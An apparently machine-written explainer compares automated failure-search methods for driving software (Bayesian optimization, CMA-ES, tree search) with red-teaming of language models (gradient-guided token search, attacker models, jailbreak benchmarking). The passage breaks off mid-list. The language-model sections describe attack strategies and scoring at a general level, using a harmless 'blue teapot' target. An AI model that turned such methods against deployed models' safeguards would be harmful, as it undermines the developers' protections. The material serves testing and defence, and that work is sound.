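# Search methods for finding AI failures: continuous driving scenarios and discrete text compared

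## Searching for failures in driving scenarios and in text

In automated failure search, a program looks for inputs that make a system violate a stated requirement. Testers of automated vehicles use simulators to search for traffic situations that lead to a violation, usually a collision. Testers of language models search for prompts that produce an output the developer meant to rule out. Both groups search because they cannot test every possible input. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers on driving in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and called the number of situations an automated car may meet "virtually infinite".

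The two fields nonetheless use mostly different methods. Driving testers tend to vary numbers, such as the gap between two cars, while language-model testers vary words. This raises the questions of how far the difference in inputs explains the difference in methods, and what each method requires.

### The search loop

Searches in both fields repeat the same cycle. The search proposes an input, runs the system under test on it, converts the outcome into a score, and uses the score to choose the next input. The system under test is the driving software or language model being searched for failures; a language model in this role is called the target model. An evaluation is one run on one input, either a driving simulation or a query to a language model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defenses for language models with several kinds of attack.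 They fit all the attacks, including those by humans, into this cycle, whose steps they call propose, score, select and update.

How well the search works depends mostly on the score. In driving, the score is often the miss distance, the closest that two vehicles come to each other during the simulation. More generally, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give each input x a score c(x) that falls below a threshold ε exactly when the system fails, so searching for failures means minimizing c. Where engineers have written the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, they can compute a "robustness" value that is large when the system satisfies the requirement by a wide margin and negative when it violates it. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic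 Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, reported that minimizing robustness found violations more consistently than sampling uniformly.

A pass-or-fail score can't guide a search because it doesn't show which attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues note that, for text, such a score essentially turns the search into random guessing. They instead had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, so that a near miss would score higher than a flat refusal.

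Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next input. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate (a fast statistical model of the score) to the evaluations so far and next tests inputs where the surrogate looks promising. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution toward the best of them. Monte Carlo tree search builds a sequence of events one step at a time and runs most of its simulations on branches that have scored well. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, by rewarding it for causing failures. For text, gradient-guided token search uses the target model's gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens (words or word pieces). An attacker model, a language model that writes inputs for the target, can revise its prompt based on the target's last reply.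 Testers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning.

### Falsification and two related tasks

Falsification means finding at least one input that makes the system violate its requirement, however improbable that input is in real use. Corso and colleagues distinguish this from two tasks that need a probability model p(x) of how often each input occurs in practice. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failing input with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system fails overall, which is the expected value, over inputs drawn from p(x), of a quantity that equals 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise.

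Suppose a car swerves into an automated vehicle's lane three metres ahead of it at motorway speed. The resulting crash is a valid falsification, even though hardly any driver does this. A search for the most likely failure would instead return a milder manoeuvre that still causes a crash but that drivers perform more often. To estimate the failure probability, a tester would weight every crash-causing manoeuvre by its frequency on real roads.

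Small changes to the cost function can turn a search for any failure into a search for the most likely one. Corso and colleagues describe one version in which the cost is c(x) while the system passes and −p(x) once it fails, so the search continues toward more probable failures after finding the first. A version that may be easier to optimize subtracts a multiple of p(x) from c(x) whether or not the system fails.

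*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the failure probability first, because an estimate of where failures lie also yields individual failures and the most likely one. This requires a credible input distribution p(x), which records of human driving can supply. Most work on text is falsification, and it is less clear what p(x) would describe for attacks on language models, because an adversary chooses the input on purpose.

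The requirement also needs to be defined carefully, because some collisions could not be prevented by any driver, and a search that counts them will readily report them. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, the United Nations rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, separates preventable from unpreventable cases by simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation.

### Two running examples

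The driving example is a cut-in, in which another car merges into the lane just in front of the automated vehicle. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets out several levels of detail at which engineers describe such a scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, a logical scenario adds parameters with a permitted range for each, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. The example uses four of UNECE's parameters: the initial speed of each car, the initial gap between them, and the sideways speed of the merging car.

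With 100 values for each parameter, the logical scenario contains 100⁴, or 10⁸, concrete scenarios. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about 32 years to run them all. Coarser grids are feasible. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) varied three cut-in parameters (a gap of 30 to 110 metres, a speed of 20 to 30 metres per second, and a lane change lasting two to three seconds) and simulated all 27,000 points of a 30 × 30 × 30 grid to learn where the hazardous scenarios were. A fourth parameter at the same resolution would have required 810,000 runs. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) call this growth the curse of dimensionality and treat it as a reason to keep the number of parameters small.

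A search with fewer parameters can also find fewer kinds of failure. In the UN-style cut-in, the merging car holds a constant forward speed and a constant sideways speed until it has changed lanes, so none of the 10⁸ points includes a driver who brakes while merging. de Gelder and Op den Camp took 362 cut-ins recorded on German motorways, simulated each at ten initial headways, and compared the results with those for simplified versions of the same cut-ins. The choice of parameters significantly affected which simulations failed, and the size of the effect varied with the driver model and the definition of failure.

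The text example is a string of 20 tokens that a tester adds to a prompt. To keep it harmless, suppose the target model has instructions never to print "blue teapot", and any output containing that phrase is a failure. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. There are 20 × 31,999 ways to change one token of a given string, or about 640,000. Nasr and colleagues cite a standard budget of 500 steps, with 512 queries each, for gradient-guided search over a 20-token string. Those 256,000 queries would cover less than half of the one-token changes to the starting string.

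### What it means for two inputs to be close

Almost every guided search assumes that inputs near a good candidate are worth trying, so it matters what "near" means.

For the cut-in, a tester can divide each parameter by the width of its range, so that metres and metres per second become comparable, and then measure the straight-line distance between scenarios. Nearby scenarios usually end in similar ways. An extra 80 centimetres of gap, one step on a 100-value grid from 30 to 110 metres, typically changes the miss distance only slightly. But some driver models in the UN rules brake only once the time to collision (the time until impact if both cars hold course and speed) drops below a threshold, so a small change in speed can decide whether the vehicle brakes in time.

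Tokens have no such scale. A vocabulary assigns each token a number, but the number is only a label, and token 500 need not resemble token 501. The simplest distance between two strings is the number of positions at which they differ. The space is enormous, but no two strings in it are far apart by this measure, since at most 20 replacements turn any 20-token string into any other. The measure is also a poor guide to effects, because replacing "big" with "large" and replacing "now" with "not" both count as one change. Nasr and colleagues observe that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways. Language models represent tokens internally as vectors, and the distances between vectors can be measured, but most points in that vector space correspond to no token, so a search that moves through it has to round its result to real tokens.

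The string also has more neighbors than a point on the cut-in grid. Changing one token can produce 640,000 other strings, while changing one parameter can produce 396 other points.

### Fixed inputs, sequences and whole prompts

The four cut-in parameters fix the scenario before the simulation starts. A tester can instead let an adversary act throughout the simulation, choosing a disturbance at every time step, such as how hard the other car brakes or how much noise a sensor adds. In an introduction to black-box safety validation, Stanford AI Lab describes searching for such sequences as much harder than searching for single disturbances, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Ten braking levels at each of 50 time steps give 10⁵⁰ sequences, which on a logarithmic scale is closer to the text example than to the cut-in grid.

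But sequences can express failures that a few fixed numbers cannot. Stanford AI Lab mentions an adaptive cruise control system that failed when the car ahead moved in a complicated pattern that ordinary sampling would rarely have produced. An adversary that acts step by step can also react to the vehicles' positions and speeds so far, if the simulator makes them available.

Text searches involve a related choice between editing tokens and writing whole prompts. Token editing replaces one or a few tokens at a time in a string of fixed length, and the result may be gibberish to a human reader. The alternative is to use an attacker model to write complete, mostly fluent prompts. Fluent text is a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so this narrows the search a great deal, but it will miss failures that only gibberish triggers. It also means that closeness between prompts depends on meaning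 rather than shared tokens. When an attacker model revises its last attempt, it changes the meaning only slightly, even if nearly every token is different.

### Levels of access

The search methods a tester can use depend on what the tester can observe. Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access for language models. With white-box access, the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input representation would change the score. At the next level, the tester can only send queries but receives the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. At the most restricted level, the tester sees only the finished output.

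In the "blue teapot" test, a tester who can see the model's probabilities can measure how close it came to printing the phrase, even when it printed something else. From the finished output alone, the tester learns only that the phrase did not appear, and needs a judge (a classifier or another language model) to rate how promising the reply was.

Driving researchers use the term "black box" a little differently. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, so a large neural network can count as one even when the tester has its weights. Black-box testers also get more information in driving than in text, because a simulation returns the vehicles' paths over time. They can use those paths to compute a miss distance without looking inside the driving software.

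### Random sampling as the baseline

The simplest search draws every input at random, without using the score. If a fraction p of inputs fail and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one failure in K draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, and finding the first failure takes 1/p draws on average. Given p, neither result depends on the size of the space, so failures would be easy to find among 10⁹⁰ strings if one string in a hundred caused a failure.

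In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested random sampling on the driving software Baidu Apollo, using a rear-end conflict with four parameters and 60,480 grid points. Of 11,000 random tests, 4.37% ended in a crash, compared with 23.02% for a guided search that takes small steps near dangerous scenarios and larger ones elsewhere. The guided search also covered 96.83% of the crash scenarios found by any of the four methods compared, while random sampling covered 25.05%. The guided search's advantage is about fivefold by crash rate but fourfold by coverage, although the two should roughly agree if both methods ran the same number of tests. In either case, the gain is in the number of distinct crashes found. Random sampling would have needed only about 23 tests on average to find its first crash, so a better method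 could save few tests when the goal is to find a single failure.

Random sampling needs more evaluations to find rarer failures. One artificial test function in *Make Full Use of Testing Information* has four dimensions and a hazardous region that fills 4.15 × 10⁻⁵ of the space. Random sampling would need about 24,000 evaluations on average to hit that region once.

The result also depends on the distribution that the tester samples from. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024) shows that, for a cut-in reduced to two parameters, crash scenarios almost never occur in natural driving. Sampling from natural driving therefore wastes nearly every simulation, and sampling uniformly over the parameter ranges finds dangerous scenarios much sooner. To estimate a failure probability, the tester then has to correct for sampling dangerous scenarios more often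 than they occur in natural driving.

For text, the baseline can be even simpler, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the small open-weight model Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, none counted as a failure. With 100 replies per request, at a default randomness setting, a judge model found at least one failure for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. A search may therefore beat a single plain query partly because it gets more tries. By the formula above, an attack that works once in a hundred attempts succeeds about 60% of the time when it gets 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of replies as the attack.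 They warn that this does not equalize computation, since an attack may also compute gradients or run an attacker model.

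## Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES over scenario parameters

Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES both search over a fixed list of numbers, such as the four cut-in parameters, and treat the driving software as a black box. Bayesian optimization keeps every earlier simulation result, which takes computation but can reduce the number of simulations needed. CMA-ES keeps only a summary of earlier results, mainly the center, shape and size of the distribution from which it draws candidates.

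### From a requirement to a score

Signal temporal logic is a version of temporal logic for measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the gap exceeds 2 metres". A tester combines them using "and", "or" and "not", and adds time operators such as "always" and "eventually", each with a time window.

The robustness value of a requirement is computed from its parts and is negative when the requirement is violated. The inequality "gap > 2" has the value gap − 2 at each moment. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

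Suppose a simulator records the gap in a cut-in every second from 0 to 5 seconds after the other car has merged, and the gaps are 12, 8, 5, 3.5, 4 and 6 metres. For the requirement "the gap always exceeds 2 metres", subtracting 2 from each gap gives 10, 6, 3, 1.5, 2 and 4. The robustness of the run is the smallest of these values, 1.5. If the smallest gap had been 1.2 metres, the robustness would have been −0.8 and the run would have been a failure. A tester might also require that the car restore some distance, so that "at some moment between seconds 3 and 5, the gap exceeds 5 metres". The values for that window are −1.5, −1 and 1, and the robustness of this requirement is the largest, 1. When the two requirements are joined by "and", the robustness is min(1.5, 1) = 1.

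Taking minimums discards information because the score depends only on the worst moment of the worst part. A run can become more dangerous elsewhere without changing its score. The parts may also have different units, such as metres and metres per second. The minimum then compares numbers with no common scale, and the tester's choice of units affects which part the search works on.

### One step of Bayesian optimization

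The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For every scenario x, tested or not, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) that expresses how uncertain the prediction is. It needs a rule for how strongly the scores of two scenarios should resemble each other. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, use a common one, which for a single parameter is

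k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here v is the variance of the score before any simulation, and ℓ is roughly the distance over which scores stay similar. After some simulations with scores y, the predictions are

μ(x) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹y and σ²(x) = v − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**,

where the matrix K holds the value of k for every pair of tested scenarios, and the vector **k** holds its value for x and each tested scenario. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the observed scores, in which nearby scenarios usually count most. The uncertainty is zero at a tested scenario and grows with distance from it.

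In this example, the initial gap is the only parameter, v = 4 and ℓ = 10 metres. Simulations at gaps of 10 and 50 metres have returned robustness values of 1 and 3, and the candidates for the next run are 20, 30 and 40 metres. The correlation between the scores at 20 and 10 metres is exp(−0.5), or 0.607, and between those at 20 and 50 metres it is 0.011. The scores at the two tested gaps are almost uncorrelated, so the prediction at 20 metres is about 0.607 × 1 + 0.011 × 3 = 0.64. The variance is about 4 × (1 − 0.607² − 0.011²) = 2.53, which gives a standard deviation of 1.59.

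An acquisition rule then uses the two numbers to choose the next scenario. The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the scenario with the smallest μ(x) − κσ(x), so a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty. With κ = 2, it picks the 30-metre gap, mainly because that gap is far from both tested ones. If the simulation there returns 0.4, refitting the surrogate to all three results gives the right-hand half of the table.

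| Initial gap | μ before | σ before | μ − 2σ before | μ after | σ after | μ − 2σ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.64 | 1.59 | −2.54 | 0.56 | 1.18 | −1.80 |
| 30 m | 0.54 | 1.96 | −3.38 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 40 m | 1.83 | 1.59 | −1.35 | 1.75 | 1.18 | −0.61 |

The search next tries a gap of 20 metres. If that run returns −0.3, the search has found a failure on its fourth simulation, at a gap where the surrogate predicted a safe run. A car that brakes only below a time-to-collision threshold could brake at once when the gap is 10 metres but too late when it is 20.

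The example kept v and ℓ fixed, but in practice the refit usually re-estimates them too. Awasthi and colleagues choose the values that make the observed scores most probable.

Other acquisition rules use the same surrogate differently. Probability of improvement picks the scenario most likely to beat the best score so far. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) adapts this rule to falsification by replacing the best score with a fixed target of 0 or −1. With a target of 0, the rule picks the scenario most likely to fail. In the example, this is again the 30-metre gap, which had a 39% probability of failing before it was simulated. Thompson sampling draws one random curve consistent with the surrogate and tests the scenario where that curve is lowest. The curves vary most where the surrogate is uncertain, so the rule explores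 without a setting like κ.

### One generation of CMA-ES

CMA-ES does not use a surrogate model. In *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, Hansen (2016) writes each candidate as m + s·z, where m is the current mean of the normal distribution, s is the step size (Hansen's symbol is σ), and z is a random vector with covariance matrix C. The matrix determines the shape of the distribution. For example, it can make short gaps and low speeds tend to occur together. With n parameters, the default batch size is 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, so a search over two parameters runs six simulations per generation.

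In this example, a cut-in has two parameters, the initial gap and the merging car's speed, each rescaled to run from 0 to 10. The search starts with mean m = (5, 5), step size s = 3 and equal spread in every direction. The table shows a possible first batch, sorted by robustness, with Hansen's default weights for computing the new mean.

| Gap | Speed | Robustness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
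| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| 6.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 0 |

The weighted average of the best three candidates is about (3, 3), and this becomes the new mean.

The covariance update then makes successful steps more likely. It measures each good candidate's step from the old mean and blends the spread of those steps into C. Here the good candidates mostly combine a shorter gap with a lower speed, so the cloud of samples stretches along that diagonal. By default, the update also reduces variance in the directions of the worst candidates. Another term uses the mean's path over several generations to account for whether its consecutive steps pointed the same way.

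The step size s depends on a similar path. s grows when recent moves of the mean point the same way, which makes the path longer than random moves would produce, and shrinks when the moves cancel out. One generation gives only weak evidence of either pattern, and in the example the default settings reduce s from 3 to about 2.9.

CMA-ES updates its covariance using steps measured from the old mean. *BEACON* (2024), which proposes a hybrid of Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES, prints a simplified formula that measures spread around the new mean. Hansen identifies that version as a different algorithm, EMNA, and shows that it shrinks the cloud in the direction of progress, so the search may settle too early. In the example, the cloud's variance along the diagonal starts at 1. The selected steps have a variance of 0.97 in that direction when measured from the old mean, but only 0.05 from the new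 one. If the BEACON experiments used the printed formula rather than a standard implementation, their results may understate what CMA-ES can do.

CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores. Squaring the six robustness values in the table, or multiplying them by 1,000, would leave the order, the weights and the next generation unchanged. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy for Low Effective Dimensionality* (2024) states that this holds for every strictly increasing function of the score. A Gaussian process lacks this property because it fits the values themselves. If the scores became 1,000 times larger while v stayed at 4, its predicted uncertainty would be far too small. Ranking doesn't solve the problem of mixed units. Changing the unit of one part of an "and" requirement can change which part is the minimum, and therefore the order of the runs.

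Because a normal distribution is unbounded, some candidates will fall outside the permitted ranges of the scenario parameters. Moving them to the nearest permitted values can disrupt the step-size control. One of Hansen's alternatives is to simulate the nearest permitted scenario and add a penalty that grows with the candidate's distance from it.

### The BEACON comparison

BEACON compared the two methods on five simulated control systems with 4 to 11 parameters. Bayesian optimization used at most 500 simulations, and CMA-ES used between 1,157 and 14,363. CMA-ES had the higher "violation rate" on some systems, but on a model of the F-16 fighter jet its rate was 53.9%, compared with 81.4% for Bayesian optimization.

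BEACON does not define the violation rate, but the rate appears to be the share of all simulations that violated the requirement, because it is the reciprocal of the number of simulations per violation, which the paper also lists. On the F-16, CMA-ES produced a violation about every 1.9 simulations and Bayesian optimization about every 1.2.

A search that finds one failure and then samples a thousand near-copies of it scores higher on this measure than a search that moves on to look for other kinds. Neither the measure nor the simulation counts show how many simulations each method needed before its first failure. CMA-ES had no budget limit, so its counts probably reflect how long it ran before stopping, and the first violation may have come much earlier. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Bayesian optimization finds a failure with fewer simulations, although it does show that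 a high share of violations is possible within 500 simulations. Both methods were also baselines for the hybrid that BEACON proposes, so the hybrid's developers had less reason to tune them.

Results on the F-16 benchmark differ widely between studies. Ramezani and colleagues tested plain Bayesian optimization on a three-parameter version and found a failure in only 5 of 20 runs, with a limit of 1,000 simulations per run. The successful runs needed 685 simulations on average. In the other study, 81.4% of at most 500 simulations were violations, so the search must have found its first violation within about 93 simulations. The two studies must differ in the requirement, the input ranges or the optimizer's settings, so the benchmark's difficulty depends on how it is set up.

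### Many parameters

A Gaussian process predicts well only near scenarios already tested, and with many parameters, almost every scenario is far from all the tested ones. Ramezani and colleagues put the practical limit for one common form of Bayesian optimization at about 10 parameters, while other researchers put it at about 20.

The search then tends to concentrate on the edges of the parameter ranges. The surrogate has data on only one side of an edge, so its uncertainty is greatest there, and the acquisition rule keeps selecting extreme values. With 40 parameters there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of extremes, so a search can use its whole budget on them without sampling any promising region densely.

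CMA-ES instead slows down because it has to learn a covariance matrix, which for n parameters has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, or 10 for 4 parameters and 820 for 40. To keep the matrix stable, CMA-ES learns it more slowly as n grows. With Hansen's default settings, the part of the update that uses the ranked batch gathers most of its information over about 160 simulations for 4 parameters and about 4,800 for 40. CMA-ES can make progress before it has learned the right shape, and the path term learns some shapes much faster, but 1,000 simulations is still a small budget for 40 parameters.

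Embeddings reduce the number of parameters to search. REMBO, for example, draws a random matrix A that turns, say, 4 numbers z into 40 scenario parameters. Bayesian optimization searches over z, and the simulator runs the scenario Az. This can work if the score depends on only a few combinations of the parameters. But Az often falls outside the permitted ranges, and moving it back to the limits makes the search test the edges too often. The tester also has to choose the size of the embedding without knowing how many combinations matter. Ramezani and colleagues note that an earlier study found Bayesian optimization with REMBO comparable to CMA-ES, but that the study used a different embedding for each problem.

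Local search regions avoid that choice. TuRBO, the method Ramezani and colleagues tested, fits a Gaussian process only within a region around the best scenario so far, so the search no longer favors the distant edges. It shrinks the region when new simulations bring no improvement and starts again elsewhere when the region becomes very small.

The tester can also supply a guess about where failures lie. The πBO method multiplies the acquisition value by a probability distribution that expresses this guess, and reduces the distribution's influence as results come in, so a wrong guess eventually stops mattering. Ramezani and colleagues used a distribution that favored the edges.

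Each method ran 20 times per requirement, with at most 1,000 simulations per run. The table shows four of the results, giving the share of runs that found a failure and, in parentheses, the average number of simulations in the successful runs. Line search tests points along random lines through the parameter space and uses no surrogate. The last column shows a deliberately simple method that alternates between combinations of extreme values and random scenarios.

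| Requirement | Parameters | Plain Bayesian optimization | TuRBO, lower confidence bound | πBO | Line search | Extremes and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission, no. 7 | 40 | 0% | 100% (242) | 5% (645) | 100% (121) | 0% |
| Chasing cars, no. 4 | 40 | 0% | 95% (717) | 0% | 10% (620) | 0% |
| Automatic transmission, second version, no. 8 | 10 | 100% (47) | 30% (679) | 100% (83) | 55% (324) | 100% (5) |
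| Neural-network controller, no. 2 | 12 | 100% (283) | 10% (415) | 35% (232) | 80% (253) | 100% (83) |

On three 40-parameter transmission requirements, including the one in the first row, plain Bayesian optimization never found a failure, while every version of TuRBO found one in 95% to 100% of runs. Searching within local regions clearly helped. But line search found a failure in every run on all three and needed fewer simulations, 75 to 127 on average, so these results do not show that a surrogate was necessary.

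The order is reversed in the last two rows. The neural-network controller fails where at least some parameters are at their limits. This suits plain Bayesian optimization, which tends to move toward those limits, while TuRBO rarely reached them. On the transmission requirement in the third row, the simple method needed five simulations on average. Testing some extreme combinations before starting any optimizer takes little compute.

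The acquisition rule can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. On the chasing-cars requirement, TuRBO succeeded in 95% of runs with the lower confidence bound, 45% with Thompson sampling, and none with probability of improvement when its target was 0. Changing that target to −1 raised the success rate to 60%.

### Jumps, flat scores and the cost of refitting

The rule k in the worked example assumes that the score changes smoothly, but the score can jump when a driving system switches from one behavior to another, for instance from following a car to overtaking it. The Gaussian process then either smooths over the jump and mispredicts on both sides, or is fitted with a small ℓ, so that test results give little information about untested scenarios anywhere in the space. A local surrogate confines both problems to the part of the space that contains the jump.

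CMA-ES tolerates jumps in the score better than Bayesian optimization does, because a jump changes the ranking of scenarios no more than a gradual slope in the same direction would. But it still needs scores that differ, and a pass-or-fail score gives every scenario in a batch the same value until the search finds a failure. Hansen treats a batch of equal scores as a sign that the tester should reconsider the score. CMA-ES can also converge on a local minimum where the system still passes. The usual remedy is to restart with a larger batch, which requires more simulations.

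The methods also differ in computing time. The standard calculation for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of simulations, so a refit with ten times as many results takes about a thousand times as long. This hardly matters after 100 one-minute simulations, but it becomes a problem when a fast simulator produces tens of thousands of results. The time CMA-ES adds per simulation depends on the number of parameters, not on how long the search has run. Hansen's formula gives about 60 microseconds per simulation for 40 parameters on a Pentium 4 processor.

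### Driving studies from 2025 and 2026

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) sorts methods for finding dangerous traffic scenarios into two families. Adversarial searches optimize for failures, while generative methods steer a model of traffic toward dangerous situations. The survey describes the central difficulty in both families as finding scenarios that cause failures but could still occur on a road.

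Awasthi and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to a motion planner that overtakes or follows a slower car on a two-lane highway. They first varied three parameters, the speeds of both cars and the distance between them, and simulated a full grid of 1,331 scenarios. The grid contained two groups of failures. In 56 scenarios the vehicle left the road, and in 52 the planner found no valid solution at the start. Bayesian optimization began with 15 spread-out simulations and found each group in fewer than 100 on average. Some runs that used probability of improvement as the acquisition function never found both groups.

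Awasthi and colleagues describe this as an order of magnitude fewer simulations than the grid. The grid is an easy baseline, though, because it is meant to map every failure, not find one example of each. Each group fills about 4% of the grid, so random draws from it would hit a given group after about 25 simulations on average and both after about 37.

The study is more informative about the choice of score. One score was the vehicle's largest sideways displacement, which rises gradually as the vehicle approaches the edge of the road. When the planner found no solution, however, the vehicle never moved, so the displacement stayed at its starting value of 1.75 metres and the failure looked like a safe run. The other score, the planner's status code, detects these failures but gives the surrogate no guidance until one occurs.

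Whether a search found both groups of failures depended on the acquisition rule. Probability of improvement with the displacement score tended to stay near the first failure it found, and it missed one of the two groups in 5 of 10 runs. With the status code, it missed a group in 2 of 10 runs. Thompson sampling found both groups with either score.

Adding the vehicle's sideways starting position, wind and road friction brought the number of parameters to six and the full grid to 19,800 scenarios. The vehicle left the road in 31% of them, and the planner found no solution in 3.6%. One run that used only the displacement score needed 472 simulations to find a case without a solution. Random sampling would need about 28 on average, and the chance of it needing more than 472 is below one in ten million. A score that ignores a type of failure can make a guided search much worse than random sampling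 at finding it. Alternating between the two scores reduced both the average number of simulations needed and how much that number varied.

Another way to save computation is to run some of the simulations at a lower frame rate. Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues do this with MFBO-Drive, described in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. They tested a neural-network driver in the simulator MetaDrive at 10, 20, 30 or 60 frames per second. Computation is proportional to the frame rate, so one run at 60 frames per second takes as much as six runs at 10. In a preliminary test of 1,000 scenarios, moving between neighboring frame rates changed the driving score by less than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 92.5% of scenarios.

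MFBO-Drive fits one surrogate that takes both the scenario and the frame rate as inputs. At each step it picks the scenario that looks most promising at 60 frames. It then runs that scenario at the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to the prediction for 60. With a probability of 10% it uses 60 frames regardless, since the search could otherwise rely on misleading results from lower frame rates.

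Each scenario was a list of 461 numbers describing the road and up to 40 other vehicles. A Gaussian process fitted to these lists had an R² of −20.7, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.83. MFBO-Drive uses the random forest instead, and measures uncertainty by how much the trees disagree.

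The gap between the two surrogates may come partly from how they were set up and tested. Osikowicz and colleagues used Scikit-learn's default settings, which fix the Gaussian process's length scale ℓ at 1. With 461 unscaled inputs, almost every new scenario is then so far from the data that the Gaussian process predicts zero. The random forest may also have had an advantage, because the data contained every scenario at all four frame rates. Unless the random splits kept those four results together, the forest had usually been trained on the test scenario at another frame rate.

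In the main comparison, each search looked for the worst scenario in a pool of 100,000, with a budget equal to 100 simulations at 60 frames. Osikowicz and colleagues repeated every search 50 times and measured the gap between the worst scenario found so far and the true worst case, averaged over the whole budget. By this measure, MFBO-Drive was 36.7% better than random search and 16.8% better than Bayesian optimization that always used 60 frames.

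MFBO-Drive's advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimization was statistically significant after one sixth of the budget (p = 0.002) but not at any later checkpoint, and by the end the two methods performed about equally well. Part of the early lead probably comes from the random phase that opens both searches. With the same share of the budget, ordinary Bayesian optimization could run 10 starting scenarios, while MFBO-Drive could run about 20 at mixed frame rates. Simulations at lower frame rates therefore helped most when the budget was very small. Osikowicz and colleagues tested only one driver in one fast simulator, and the benefit with other drivers and simulators would depend on how well low-fidelity runs predict high-fidelity ones.

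## Tree search and reinforcement learning in adaptive stress testing

In the studies above, Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES fixed every number in a scenario before the simulation started. Adaptive stress testing picks disturbances one time step at a time while the simulation runs, which suits it to much longer lists of numbers. If a pedestrian's movements and the errors in a car's sensors take six numbers per step, a 50-step simulation takes 300, and plain Bayesian optimization already failed on several requirements with only 40. The longer list is manageable because a disturbance at step 10 can't change anything that happened earlier, so a search can keep a promising opening and try many continuations.

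### The most likely path to a failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They looked for the most likely failure because almost any such system can fail under some sequence of events.

They treat the search as a Markov decision process. In such a process, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the state covers the whole simulator, including the system under test. The action is a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's acceleration, and a probability model p(x | s) gives the likelihood of each disturbance in state s. The agent looks for the sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure and has the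 largest product

p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · …

Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so the reward at each step is log p(x | s), because the sum of the logarithms is largest when the product of the probabilities is largest. When the simulation ends, the agent also receives a bonus R if the system failed, or −d if it did not, where d is the miss distance.

The failure bonus R has to be large enough to outweigh the likelihood terms. Suppose a harmless path has log-likelihoods that sum to −50 and misses a collision by 20 metres, for a total score of −70. A path to a collision needs less likely disturbances, which sum to −90. With R = 0, the harmless path scores higher and the search settles on it. With R = 100, the collision path scores 10, and likelihood then only affects how failures rank against each other.

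### Tree search over random seeds

The ACAS X prototype was a compiled program whose internal state the agent could not observe. Lee and colleagues worked around this by controlling the simulator's random number generator. At each step, the search supplies a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from p(x | s). The same seeds always reproduce the same simulation, so the list of seeds used so far can stand in for the hidden state.

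Monte Carlo tree search stores these lists in a tree. Each iteration runs one simulation:

1. Starting at the root, the search follows seeds that are already in the tree. At a node with N visits, it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the seed's average total reward so far, n is how often the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of exploration.
2. When it reaches a list of seeds that is not in the tree, it adds a node for it.
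3. It finishes the simulation with random seeds.
4. It updates the average Q of every seed it followed in the tree.

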